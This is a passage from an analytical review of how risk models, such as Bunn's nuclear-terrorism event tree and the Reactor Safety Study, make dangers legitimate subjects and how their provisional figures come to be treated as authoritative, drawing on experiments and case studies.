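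Bunn had access to policy-makers both before and after the model. He had been an adviser to the White House science office, and in 2002 he testified to a House subcommittee on preventing nuclear terrorism. For the later period, *Nuclear Terrorism Risks* lists a joint US-Russian threat assessment from 2011 and a dinner briefing for members of Congress in 2017.

The attacks of September 2001 are the obvious rival explanation for the attention. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, writes that after them "all things nuclear (except nuclear terrorism)" became a lower priority in US security planning. The White House based its 2002 security strategy partly on the fear that hostile states would arm terrorists. Allison's book and Lugar's poll followed, both before Bunn's article. The article appeared in a special issue on nuclear terrorism, so the journal had judged the subject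 worth a whole issue before readers saw the model.

The attacks can't explain all of it either. The US government study that Bunn cited on crude bombs dates from 1977. Bunn also told the senators that security at nuclear sites in the former Soviet Union had improved dramatically over fifteen years, so the work to improve it began in about 1993. The break-up of the Soviet Union, which left large stocks of bomb material under weak guard, explains that work better than either the attacks or a model does.

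Bunn describes earlier models from 1984 and 1997. Neither seems to have brought the subject anything like the attention that followed the attacks, which suggests that a model cannot make the subject legitimate by itself.

The policy that came closest to Bunn's advice arrived less than three years after his article. Bunn (2009) recounts in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism* that Obama called nuclear terrorism "the most immediate and extreme threat to global security" and announced an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. The timing is equally consistent with the model having persuaded the White House and with the effect of years of advocacy, since Bunn and his colleagues had been urging governments to secure such material since at least 2002. If Porter is right, an elected president also needs a number less than an agency official does.

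The model could have been more useful to lower-level officials, who need a defensible way to decide which sites to secure first. Bunn told the senators that nobody had a comprehensive list ranking the world's nuclear stockpiles by risk of theft, and that a government programme was trying to produce one. The committee was already holding hearings on nuclear terrorism by then, so the model probably did more to help specialists argue about where the danger lay than to persuade anyone that it was worth studying.

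### A study ordered by Congress

War between nuclear states better suggests that models can make a disputed danger a legitimate subject, although the argument there began with a shortage of models. In 2008 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published "Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence" in the magazine of an engineering honour society. He wrote that estimating the risk was critical but that analyses attempting to do so were lacking. He proposed that "several prestigious scientific and engineering bodies" estimate how often deterrence could be expected to fail.

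According to Scouras, the proposal "ultimately led to a congressionally mandated study" of methods for analysing the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, set up a committee to carry out the study.

Governments already took nuclear war seriously and had planned for it for decades. Hellman wanted them to treat its likelihood as a question for research. Scouras says officials usually judge that likelihood by intuition, even when they argue for missile defences or deep cuts in weapons on the ground that deterrence is unreliable. He concedes that research may never produce a precise answer, but thinks the attempt could still yield insights useful for policy. On that view, the question can be legitimate even if no estimate ever has much authority.

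Scouras is well placed to know how the study came about, but he isn't neutral. He began discussing the idea with Hellman in June 2008, when Scouras was chief scientist of an office at the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Hellman later wrote a chapter of Scouras's book, and Scouras joined the National Academies committee. In his preface, Scouras doesn't name any legislator or staff member who took up the proposal, and the committee was still at work in 2021, thirteen years after Hellman's article. By then Russia had re-emerged as a serious nuclear threat and North Korea had a small arsenal. Either could have led Congress to act without Hellman, or made it more willing to listen to him.

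### Budgets and funding rules

Managers also use numbers to win funding to address dangers that their listeners already accept. For *Risky Business*, Alexander (2024) interviewed chief information security officers and risk managers about why their organisations put numbers on the risk of cyberattacks. They said the numbers helped persuade executives to approve budgets. They valued the numbers for seeming objective to other people, though they knew the assessments were subjective. The security officers were fairly relaxed about this. The risk managers, who did more of the calculating, were more likely to hope that continual improvement would one day make the numbers objectively true.

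None of the interviewees was using the assessments to help the organisation learn, although advocates often promote this benefit. This is a difficulty for Downes and Hobbs's view that models are valuable mainly because they help experts think and argue together. An executive can approve a budget because of a number without discussing how anyone arrived at it.

Alexander calls such an assessment an "enabling device" because it lets managers get support for projects they already want. The work is a one-year master's thesis that relies on managers' accounts of why their requests succeeded. The executives might have given different reasons, such as news that a competitor had been hacked. Measuring the effect of the numbers would require comparing these requests with similar requests without numbers. The managers were also seeking money for a recognised problem, which is easier than getting people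 to recognise a new one.

When a danger is well established, funders may start to demand models of it. In *The Perverse Incentives of Climate Integration*, the philosopher of science Eric Winsberg (2026) argues that this has happened with climate change, and that funders push researchers in health, farming and fisheries to include projections that climate science can't reliably supply. Global climate models describe large-scale change over many decades well, but are much weaker on local rainfall over the next ten or twenty years. A health researcher may need a forecast of wildfire smoke in one region for the next 12 years and find none with a responsible statement of its uncertainty. The researcher then uses whatever projection is available to show compliance with the funder's demand.

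Winsberg thinks this can mislead readers about policy too. If a health study assumes that smoke will get worse, readers may conclude that nothing can be done about it locally. They may then overlook prescribed burning, in which land managers set small fires to prevent large ones.

Winsberg's evidence that funders demand projections is uneven. He quotes calls for researchers to "quantify climate-related risks", and says that some funders won't consider proposals without projections. But his table of eight funding initiatives contains much weaker language. The US National Institutes of Health "encourages" work on climate and health, and a grant programme in British Columbia asks how to improve public messages about climate hazards. The strongest language comes from New Zealand's water research institute, which says researchers "must account for" possible climate impacts, but they could do that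 without a numerical forecast. Winsberg argues philosophically from examples, so he can't show how common the practice is.

If he is right about even some of these fields, counting models is a poor way to measure how much they legitimise a subject. Concern about climate change came first in these cases, and the projections followed because funders wanted them.

### Whose danger counts?

Some critics accept that models can legitimise a subject but object to what the models leave out. Political scientists who use a threshold from the Correlates of War Project count a conflict as a war only after 1,000 battle-related deaths. Their data exclude a conflict with 900 such deaths, however much it matters to the people living through it.

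Bunn's event tree has a boundary of this kind, because it covers only nuclear explosions. It leaves out attacks on a reactor's cooling system and bombs that scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The boundary suits his purpose, but a government that took the tree as its whole picture of nuclear terrorism could neglect both. Downes and Hobbs praise models but similarly warn that putting a complicated process into mathematical form may hide some of its most important features.

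Studies of cybersecurity take the criticism further. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, examined a European Union scheme for certifying digital products, in which evaluators score how vulnerable each product is. Aanonsen argues that the scores "legitimise some visions of security over others", favour certain vendors and extend the EU's power over global markets. Aanonsen and Augestad Knudsen (2025), in *Riskification and the production of threat*, compared parts of Prevent, a British counter-terrorism programme, with EINSTEIN, a US government system that flags unusual activity on computer networks. Prevent relies more on prior ideas of what normal and threatening people are like, while EINSTEIN looks for departures from a usual pattern. A system like EINSTEIN might flag an employee for logging in when nobody else does, such as at three in the morning.

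They conclude that the production of insecurity "has little to do with real or imagined risk". That seems too strong, because the software that determines whether the employee looks suspicious doesn't determine whether the employee stole any files. The EU scheme, like any certificate, favours vendors whose products pass. Whether that is a fault depends partly on whether those products are harder to break into, which an interpretive study can't settle. The more modest criticism is persuasive, though: once an institution allocates effort by a score, people will find it harder to get attention for a danger the score omits.

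Aanonsen also gives an example of an event that, like the attacks of 2001, drew attention to a subject. After the discovery of Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, scholars, journalists and officials began to treat cyberattacks as far more important to military strategy.

Research on existential risk studies dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and the dispute there concerns moral assumptions. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise the "techno-utopian approach", whose supporters value a future of technologically enhanced beings, want to maximise total well-being, and give overwhelming weight to the distant future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Under that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable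 human life without major technical progress belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp reasonably doubt that many people would class the two together.

The same assumptions can overwhelm a calculation. Cremer and Kemp cite a low-range estimate that 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. An analyst who counts all those future people gets

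10^16 × 10^−6 = 10^10

or ten billion lives saved on average, more than the number of people now alive. An analyst who counts only the roughly eight billion alive today gets 8,000. They agree completely about how likely extinction is and how much the policy would help, but one answer is more than a million times larger.

Cremer and Kemp object that a small and unrepresentative group, supported by very rich donors, has built its moral views into the study of dangers that affect everyone. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some of those would want to maximise total well-being. They want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethical question of whether and why that would matter, and they want the public to have more say over policy.

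One reply is that critics can attack an assumption more easily once someone has written it down. Cremer and Kemp could object to Bostrom's definition because he had published it, and a reader who rejects the 10^16 figure can replace it and recalculate. An official who relies on intuition also makes moral assumptions, but nobody else can inspect them. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular moral view may be correct. But this reply applies best to people with the training to redo the calculation and the standing to get their version heard, and people outside the field may have neither.

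Cremer and Kemp want the techno-utopian approach to lose influence, but they say it played an important role in establishing the field and drawing attention to human extinction. Because they are critics of the approach, this is fairly good evidence that a framework with contested assumptions can help people take a subject seriously. However, the framework was mainly a set of definitions and moral arguments, and the field also received hundreds of millions of dollars from donors. Cremer and Kemp don't separate the appeal of the ideas from the effect of the money.

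### Separating the model from the demand

A historian could test the claim by counting hearings, grants and publications on several dangers, perhaps including reactor accidents and nuclear winter, before and after the first prominent model of each. The counts could then be compared with those for a danger that drew attention after a similar shock but had no such model. Suppose hearings on nuclear terrorism rose from two a year to ten after 2001 and stayed at ten after Bunn's model appeared in 2006. The model would then have had no visible effect on Congress. A rise after 2006 would be harder to interpret, because some new worry could have prompted both the model and the hearings.

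A count of the model's citations would be more useful if it separated newcomers from people who already studied nuclear terrorism. If only the latter cited the model, it may have improved their arguments without making the subject any more legitimate. It would be evidence of greater legitimacy if a physicist or a foundation that had avoided the subject as too speculative took it up after reading Bunn. Researchers could interview such newcomers to check whether the model was the reason.

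The most useful evidence about Hellman's proposal would be drafts of the legislation and the recollections of the staff who wrote it. If the staff first considered such a study after reading his article or meeting him, Scouras's account would be much stronger. If they had already wanted one because of Russia or North Korea, Hellman may have supplied a convenient justification.

An experiment could separate legitimacy from authority. Researchers would randomly assign grant reviewers or officials to read one of three descriptions of an unfamiliar danger: a plain account, the same account divided into steps, or the steps with probabilities and a total. Each person would then say whether the danger deserved study and how much money they would spend on preventing it now.

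If the steps alone made people more willing to support research, that would favour Downes and Hobbs's view that breaking up the question is what matters. If only the version with a total did so, its apparent precision would explain the effect. If the total increased spending on prevention but not interest in research, it would have gained authority without making the subject more legitimate. Reviewers reading about an invented danger may not behave like senators after a real attack, so the experiment would complement the historical work rather than replace it.

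## Why do provisional numbers come to be treated as authoritative?

Someone who meets a model's output in a speech or a footnote may be unable to tell that its author expected to revise it. *False numbers as formalizing practices* (Lampland, 2010) describes a small case of this at a university on the US West Coast. Professors on a committee questioned the number of parking spaces in a long-range planning document because the university expected many more students. After several rounds of questions, a senior administrator burst out, "It's just a false number, o.k.?" The professors fell silent and the committee moved on.

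The planners had needed some figure for parking to get on with the rest of the plan, but the professors had taken the figure for a considered forecast.

### Who knows that a number is provisional?

Lampland, a sociologist, calls the parking figure a provisional number, although the administrator described it differently. People use provisional numbers to set the limits of a task and argue about options. She reserves "false number" for figures that people write down while they are still learning to keep records.

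Her main example of a false number comes from Hungary in the early 1950s. The Stalinist state wanted cooperative farms to record each member's labour and pay people accordingly. Many members thought everyone should be paid the same and saw no point in the records. "Everyone has a stomach," one explained. In 1953 local officials nominated a bookkeeper for an accounting competition and praised her for finishing the financial plan on time, "although not entirely in accord with reality". The officials wanted farms to get into the habit of keeping accounts, and were prepared to wait for accurate ones.

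The National Bank eventually sent auditors to review the farms' annual reports, and officials began to punish managers for neglected books. Inaccurate entries that had once counted as progress became faults because the readers and their purposes had changed.

Lampland explains the parking dispute in a similar way. A provisional number works only while the people using it agree that it is provisional. A group with another purpose may read it as a precise description. Bunn's 29 percent was open to this misreading from the start. He wrote for specialists who could change his inputs, but anyone could quote the result to people who couldn't.

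Her evidence for the Hungarian story is good because she worked from archives. The parking story is an anecdote, and she takes most of her other examples of provisional numbers from other scholars. None of these examples involves an official who trusted a risk estimate too much.

### Conditions drop off

A figure can also lose its conditions as people repeat it. Reported in full, Bunn's estimate is a 29 percent chance of a terrorist nuclear attack somewhere in the world over ten years, if his illustrative inputs and the structure of his model are about right. A writer short of space has to keep the 29 percent to have anything to report, but could cut the place, the period or the assumptions and the sentence would still make sense.

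Small losses add up quickly. Suppose a figure has four conditions, and each writer who repeats it has a 90 percent chance of keeping each one. After five retellings, the chance that all four are still there is

0.9^20 = 0.12

or about one in eight. The 90 percent is invented, but the process runs in one direction, because a writer who copies from the last retelling can't restore a condition that has already gone. The estimates of nuclear terrorism lost their time periods and places in just this way.

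Researchers sometimes play down a model's provisional character deliberately. Lampland argues that they have to if they want somebody to try it out, since they must insist on this policy over the alternatives. In her examples from factory management, early followers of Frederick Winslow Taylor, who wanted to run factories by measuring and timing work, promised great results long before their techniques were fully working. Enthusiasts for Toyota's production methods later did much the same. When a factory failed to get the promised results, advocates of both systems blamed the way managers had carried them out, so the failure didn't count against the model.

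Lampland overstates the case when she says advocates must do this. Drug companies routinely get permission to test treatments they admit may fail, because regulators expect a trial to settle the matter. The temptation is probably stronger where there is no procedure for testing a proposal. An adviser who wants a government to secure uranium can't test the plan against a real terrorist plot, and so has an obvious reason to sound sure.

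### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that people who are committed to a technology but don't produce the figures about it tend to trust those figures more than the people who do. MacKenzie, a sociologist, had studied ballistic missile guidance systems. The engineers who produce an accuracy figure for a missile know which tests and assumptions went into it, so they have many reasons to doubt it. Managers and officers who are committed to the missile but didn't do the calculations see mainly the finished figure. Opponents of the programme and supporters of rival weapons also doubt it.

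On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts high, dips in the middle and rises again, so the "trough" is where people feel most certain.

The dispute over nuclear terrorism fits this pattern fairly well. Bunn doubted his own number, Allison cited it with confidence although he hadn't built the model, and Mueller thought the danger was exaggerated. But these are only three people, and Allison had judged an attack more likely than not before Bunn's article appeared, so his confidence could have come mostly from that earlier judgment rather than from his distance from the model.

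The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged the certainty trough after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who work with them. The trough depends on a clear line between people who produce knowledge and people who use it, and she found that line hard to draw. Several groups in different places contribute to one climate model. A scientist who writes the ocean code, for example, may rely on another group's cloud code, and so be a producer of one part and a user of the other.

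Lahsen also disputes the assumption that modellers are the best judges of their own model's accuracy, arguing that some users are sometimes better able to identify its shortcomings. For example, a scientist who measures real clouds may be quicker to notice that the simulated ones are wrong.

Her objection applies to Bunn too. He was frank about the weakness of his inputs, but he still trusted one of the model's results too much. He seems to have missed the error that made counterterrorism look much better than site security, which a reader could have found by checking the arithmetic, without any particular knowledge of terrorism.

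MacKenzie's graph may still describe who usually feels most certain, even if the people closest to a model miss some of its faults. But an official who asks only the modeller how far to trust the model could get an honest answer that is too favourable.

### Mistaking the model for the world

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) offers an explanation for why a modeller who knows that the inputs are guesses might still trust the output too much. It uses "model-land" for the world inside a model, as distinct from the real one. The sentence "Better site security lowers the ten-year risk from 29 to 14 percent" is true in Bunn's model-land, but people can use the same sentence to make a claim about the real world, where it may not be true.

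Running a model more times gives a more precise average but no new information about terrorists. Suppose an analyst runs Bunn's model 10,000 times with randomly varied inputs. If the answers typically vary by about ten percentage points, the analyst will know their average to within about a tenth of a point. A million runs would narrow that to a hundredth. But Bunn assumed that terrorists have only four routes to nuclear material, and no number of runs could show whether there is a fifth.

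Thompson and Smith are particularly wary of using a model to find the "optimal" decision. They argue that decisions hold up better when they rest on estimates of real-world quantities, with the uncertainty stated openly. One reason is that a search for the best-scoring policy will tend to favour policies that the model mistakenly overrates. An official who chose between Bunn's two policy examples by their printed results would have picked counterterrorism, the example that contains the error.

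Weather forecasters can compare each forecast with the next day's weather, which regularly reminds them that their model isn't the world, but analysts of nuclear terrorism have no similar check. Thompson and Smith think it is still useful to explain why current models aren't good enough for a particular question. An analyst whose client has asked for a number would find that advice hard to follow.

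They warn about how people reason but don't establish how often modellers make the mistake. Lahsen's fieldwork comes closer to direct evidence, but it covers only climate modellers, who have far more observations to check their models against than anyone studying nuclear terrorism does.

### One figure to act on

Many institutions have to settle on one figure before they can act, even when everybody involved knows it is rough. A county, for example, can't send a homeowner a tax bill for somewhere between $2,000 and $5,000.

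Lampland takes an example from Isaac Martin's history of American property taxes. In the decades after the Second World War, local officials, nearly all elected or politically appointed, valued each property for tax purposes. They favoured their supporters, took bribes from businesses and treated poor people and people of colour more harshly. Their valuations bore little relation to market prices, and Martin found that everyone taking part knew this, but counties still used them to collect taxes. When courts pressed for standard valuations, taxpayers revolted in the 1970s, partly because many had benefited from the old ones.

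The tax figures therefore had practical effects even though no one believed them. This complicates the idea that people act on numbers because they trust them too much. A government might use a 29 percent risk in a budget because officials think it is accurate, or because a form requires a probability and no other figure is available. Officials may also want a number that protects them from a charge of favouritism, as Porter's work suggests. Stronger caveats would help only if officials believed the figure.

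When people have to make a single decision, the range they discussed can also go unrecorded. Suppose the university's planners expected to need between 1,500 and 3,000 parking spaces and decided to build 2,000. Even if they were clear about their uncertainty at the meeting, the construction budget would contain only the 2,000, and someone who read it five years later could easily mistake that number for the planners' forecast.

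A model has a further advantage when it has no competitors. The geographer Mike Hulme, writing about how climate models gained authority, points out that they offer "novel access to the distant future". Nobody can measure the climate of 2100, so a planner who needs a figure for it will probably take one from a model. Bunn's model was in a similar position, although it had much less science behind it. Other sources also gave estimates, but Bunn's was one of the few that let readers see where the number came from.

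### Do equations impress readers?

The explanations so far concern what happens to a number after publication. Mathematics may also impress people as soon as they see it, whatever it means.

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested this with 200 American adults recruited through a website that pays people for small online tasks. All said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food-sharing among fishers and hunters in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects Black and white job seekers. Eriksson picked one of the two at random and added a sentence saying that "a mathematical model" had been developed to describe "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract was about sequential effects, and the equation's symbols referred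 to nothing in either one.

Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the abstract with the meaningless equation 4.7 points more than the other one. The effect depended heavily on the participants' field of study.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
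| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |

The overall effect is small, a little over a fifth of the typical spread in people's scores. Among those with "other" degrees it is about three-fifths of the spread, though that group had only 31 people. The medical group is too small to draw much from. Experience of reading research didn't reduce the effect either, since it was at least as strong in people who had read over 100 reports as in those who had read 10 to 100.

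Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training are in awe of what they can't check. He didn't test that explanation, and he accepts that the groups may differ in other ways. He cites an earlier experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience similarly made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

The extra sentence claimed that the researchers had developed a model, so even readers who skipped the equation might have given them credit for additional work, which would explain part of the result. Eriksson could have checked this by adding an equally irrelevant sentence without mathematics, such as one claiming that the researchers had also carried out interviews. If that had also raised the ratings by five points, the equation would have had no additional effect.

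The experiment is also more relevant to legitimacy than to authority. Eriksson told participants about conference organisers who choose the best research from short abstracts, then asked them to judge quality. He didn't ask whether they believed the findings or would spend money because of them. If the result holds up, a formula might help a paper on nuclear terrorism get into a conference, even if the formula is meaningless. That would be some support, though uncomfortable, for the claim that models help a subject get a hearing.

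### Do numbers make officials readier to act?

US intelligence agencies have long worried that numbers make guesses look scientific. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate stated that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend", and the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 that it did not condone percentages. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this worry directly, which they believed nobody had done before in national security.

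They reasoned that if numbers create an illusion of rigour, officials who receive them should behave differently in at least one of three ways. The officials might be more willing to approve a risky action. They might react more strongly to any estimate, so that good prospects looked better and bad ones worse. Or they might see less need to wait for more information.

The main sample was 208 students at an advanced military college, most of them serving officers. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see probabilities either in words, such as "likely", or as equivalent percentages, such as 65 percent. They also varied whether the prospects were good, middling or poor. Participants then rated their support for the action, and for waiting, on seven-point scales. Another 199 officials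 at a second college read only the middling version of the hostage story, and 1,458 members of the public did the full exercise online.

None of the three predictions held. In the main sample of officials, numbers lowered average support by 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply that a true increase of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. At the second college, support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Each shift was nearly half the typical spread in people's answers. Members of the public also became more cautious, by 0.45 points on average.

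This is the best evidence against the fear that numbers create false rigour. If officials had treated "65 percent" as a scientific finding and "likely" as a hunch, the numbers should have made them bolder or less interested in further intelligence. Instead, the numbers had no clear effect on support in most of the officials' scenarios and made them more careful in the hostage case.

It is less clear that numbers themselves make people careful. The researchers turned each phrase into a percentage near the middle of an equal slice of the scale, so "unlikely" became 35 percent. But a review of how people ordinarily use such words, which Friedman and colleagues cite, puts "unlikely" at 16 percent. In the middling hostage story, analysts thought it unlikely that the raid would harm innocent civilians. Officials who read "35 percent" may have seen a much greater danger than those who read "unlikely",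 and opposed the raid because of it. Participants with the verbal version did see a scale showing the order of the terms, which may have reduced the problem. Still, the numbers' apparent rigour could have increased support for the raid, with the less attractive odds masking the effect.

Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the caution came from thinking harder about risk or from a dislike of numerical judgements. They checked whether the percentages had confused people and found that those who received them were, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions.

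Both versions of the hostage story also included a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. A figure retold five times may have lost that warning, so the experiment can't rule out that a number without it misleads people. The experiment's percentages also didn't come from a model with a formula.

That difference may explain why the two experiments seem to disagree. Eriksson's participants saw an equation that made no sense, while the officials saw percentages they could understand. A reader can ask whether a 65 percent chance of finding the hostages justifies a raid, but can do little with meaningless symbols except admire or ignore them. If this explanation is right, Bunn's formula is more likely than his 29 percent figure to give readers undeserved confidence. Nobody has tested this on risk models.

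### Numbers and the people who produce them

Using numbers did cause problems at an earlier stage, when people were estimating the probabilities. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public to make their own estimates. The researchers could check the answers to most of the 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some people answered in percentages and the rest chose from seven phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain".

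The researchers scored each answer by squaring its distance from the truth. Someone who gives a statement an 80 percent chance of being true scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if it is true and 0.8², or 0.64, if it is false. Lower scores are better, and the method penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Officials who used percentages scored 14 percent worse on accuracy than those who used phrases. Their estimates were also more extreme, averaging 26 points from fifty-fifty, compared with 19 for the phrases. The accuracy gap shrank to 6 percent when the researchers scored the phrases by their everyday meanings, and it came mostly from the weakest performers. Among the better-performing half of officials, the difference was not statistically reliable.

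The scale could explain part of this. Someone who feels 98 percent sure can write "98 percent", but the closest phrase, "almost certain", also covers much lower figures. The researchers say they can't yet tell whether numbers change how people think or only how they report their thinking.

Training also seems to reduce this kind of overconfidence. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) studied the judgements of 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

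The second experiment strengthens Lahsen's case against assuming that the people who produce estimates are the most likely to doubt them. An estimate may be too confident when an analyst first writes it down, before anyone has left out a condition or quoted it in a speech. Bunn's caution may have been unusual.

### Direct evidence and case studies

Controlled experiments have tested only the effects of presentation, and they don't support a general fear of numbers. Using percentages made less skilled estimators overconfident, but it didn't make officials more willing to act. The evidence that equations impress readers comes from one modest experiment that lacked an important control.

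Comparing later documents with the originals also provides direct evidence that later documents leave out the conditions attached to a number. It doesn't show how often this happens or whether it has ever changed a decision. The explanations based on the misreading of planning figures, the certainty trough and the need for one figure rest on case studies. The model-land explanation is mainly an argument, with some support from Lahsen's fieldwork.

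A researcher could learn a lot by tracing Bunn's 29 percent through every document that cites it and recording which conditions each writer kept. Interviews with officials who used the figure would be harder to get but more useful, because they could show whether clearer caveats would have mattered. Caveats might have helped officials who thought the figure was a measurement, but would have made little difference to any who knew it was an illustration and used it because they needed a number.

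## What happened when governments relied on contested models?

Nobody has yet traced Bunn's 29 percent figure from document to document, but the use of three other contested models is better documented. One estimated the risk of reactor accidents, another ranked biological weapons, and the third predicted the climate after a nuclear war. Outside experts examined all three after officials or campaigners had started using them, which makes it easier to distinguish each model's faults from the way people used it.

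### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), agency historian Thomas Wellock writes that AEC officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, but that until the late 1960s engineers had neither the data nor an accepted method to prove it.

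The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce the estimate. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, calls the task "mind-boggling" because a modern reactor has thousands of safety components. According to papers that the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the AEC said in 1972 that the study would help it advise on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident.

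The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, took about sixty people three years. It combined event trees with fault trees, which start from a failure and work backwards to its possible causes. Suppose an emergency pump stops either because it breaks, which happens one time in 1,000, or because it loses power. It loses power only if the grid fails, one time in 100, and the backup generator also fails, one time in 50. The chance of losing both supplies is one in 5,000, so the pump stops about 1.2 times in 1,000. An engineer with records for the parts can calculate this number without seeing the whole system fail.

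Rasmussen's team used such calculations to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. For the hundred reactors the team expected by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance each year that at least one core would melt, or about 14 percent over thirty years.

The reassurance came from the next stage, in which the team estimated harm. It expected most core melts to kill nobody, because the containment building and the ground beneath would hold back most of the radioactivity. It put the chance of an accident that killed at least ten people at one in three million per reactor per year, or about one melt in 150. The worst accident it reported would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards and had a chance of about one in a billion.

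### Reactors and meteorites

The team published a short executive summary with the study. It compared a hundred reactors with other dangers, including these:

| Event in the United States | At least 100 deaths | At least 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Hurricane | Once in 5 years | Once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | Once in 20 years | Once in 50 years |
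| Meteorite impact | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |

The table's figures for aeroplane crashes and hurricanes came from counts of past events, but its figures for reactors and meteorites came from calculations about events that nobody had seen. Reviewers of the 1974 draft asked the team to mark on its graphs where experience stopped and extrapolation began, but the team didn't.

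The table also counts only deaths soon after the accident. Elsewhere in the summary, the team estimated that an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Thirty years at that rate would mean about 5,000 cancers. At the same probability, the team's figures give fewer than ten early deaths. The team explained in a footnote to the summary that the graphs showed only early deaths, but labelled the graphs just "fatalities".

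The summary did contain caveats. A note under the graphs put the uncertainty in the probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. The team conceded that it couldn't prove it had thought of every important accident, and it left society to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

The NRC's press release, issued the day the study was published, was less careful. According to Hendrie's papers, it called the study "an objective and meaningful estimate" and said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce "fatal accidents" than other human activities. The summary had limited this comparison to accidents that kill large numbers of people, but the press release omitted that condition.

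### What the Lewis group found

In 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, the agency appointed seven experts to review the study. The group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, included earlier critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged event trees and fault trees a sound method and thought the NRC should use it more. But they said they couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and were certain only that it had "greatly understated" the uncertainty.

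Some of the trouble came from failures with a common cause, such as a fire that burns through the cables of several safety systems at once. Multiplying the systems' separate failure rates then makes an accident look far too unlikely. The group wasn't convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the total risk as Rasmussen's team believed.

A real fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 gave the team a chance to apply its methods to an actual event. Four of the reactor's pressure relief valves failed after five and a half hours. The team wanted to know how likely they had been to fail sooner, when the reactor was hotter and the failure would have been more dangerous. It assumed that the valves failed at random, with an average life of five and a half hours, and calculated

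1 − e^(−1) = 0.63

or a 63 percent chance. But the valves hadn't failed at random. They ran on compressed air, and the operators had used it up by opening and closing them. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same formula would give a car that had gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

The model's assumption of random failure was wrong. The group also found a plainer mistake in the treatment of groundwater. Rasmussen's team had written that radioactive strontium reaching a small river would stay well below the legal limit, but Lewis and colleagues used the study's own figures and calculated contamination at ten times the limit.

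Some of the errors made the risk look too high. The team had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, though improvisation had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. Many of the inputs also reflected regulators' cautious assumptions. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* went further than Lewis did and argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12 and that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. (EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, the American power industry's research body.) The two reviews disagreed about the direction of the error but agreed that the stated uncertainty was far too small. In a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen accepted this too.

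Lewis and colleagues criticized the executive summary separately, calling it "a poor description of the contents of the report" and objecting to its soothing tone. It was by far the most widely read part, and people had misused it to argue that the risks of reactors were acceptable. Lewis and colleagues thought an executive summary should give a busy decision-maker the main findings, but that the study team had written this one to interpret the study for the public. They thought the NRC should have published any comparison with other hazards as a separate document.

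Few readers could have used the full report to correct the summary. It was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and Lewis and colleagues found its calculations hard to follow. Outside reviewers struggled for the same reason. The report's team had also become defensive, although Lewis's group had some sympathy for people who faced "both rational and irrational attack".

The summary's factor of five was a caveat of sorts, but it understated the uncertainty. Even a careful reader who took it seriously would have been too confident in putting the chance of a core melt between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000.

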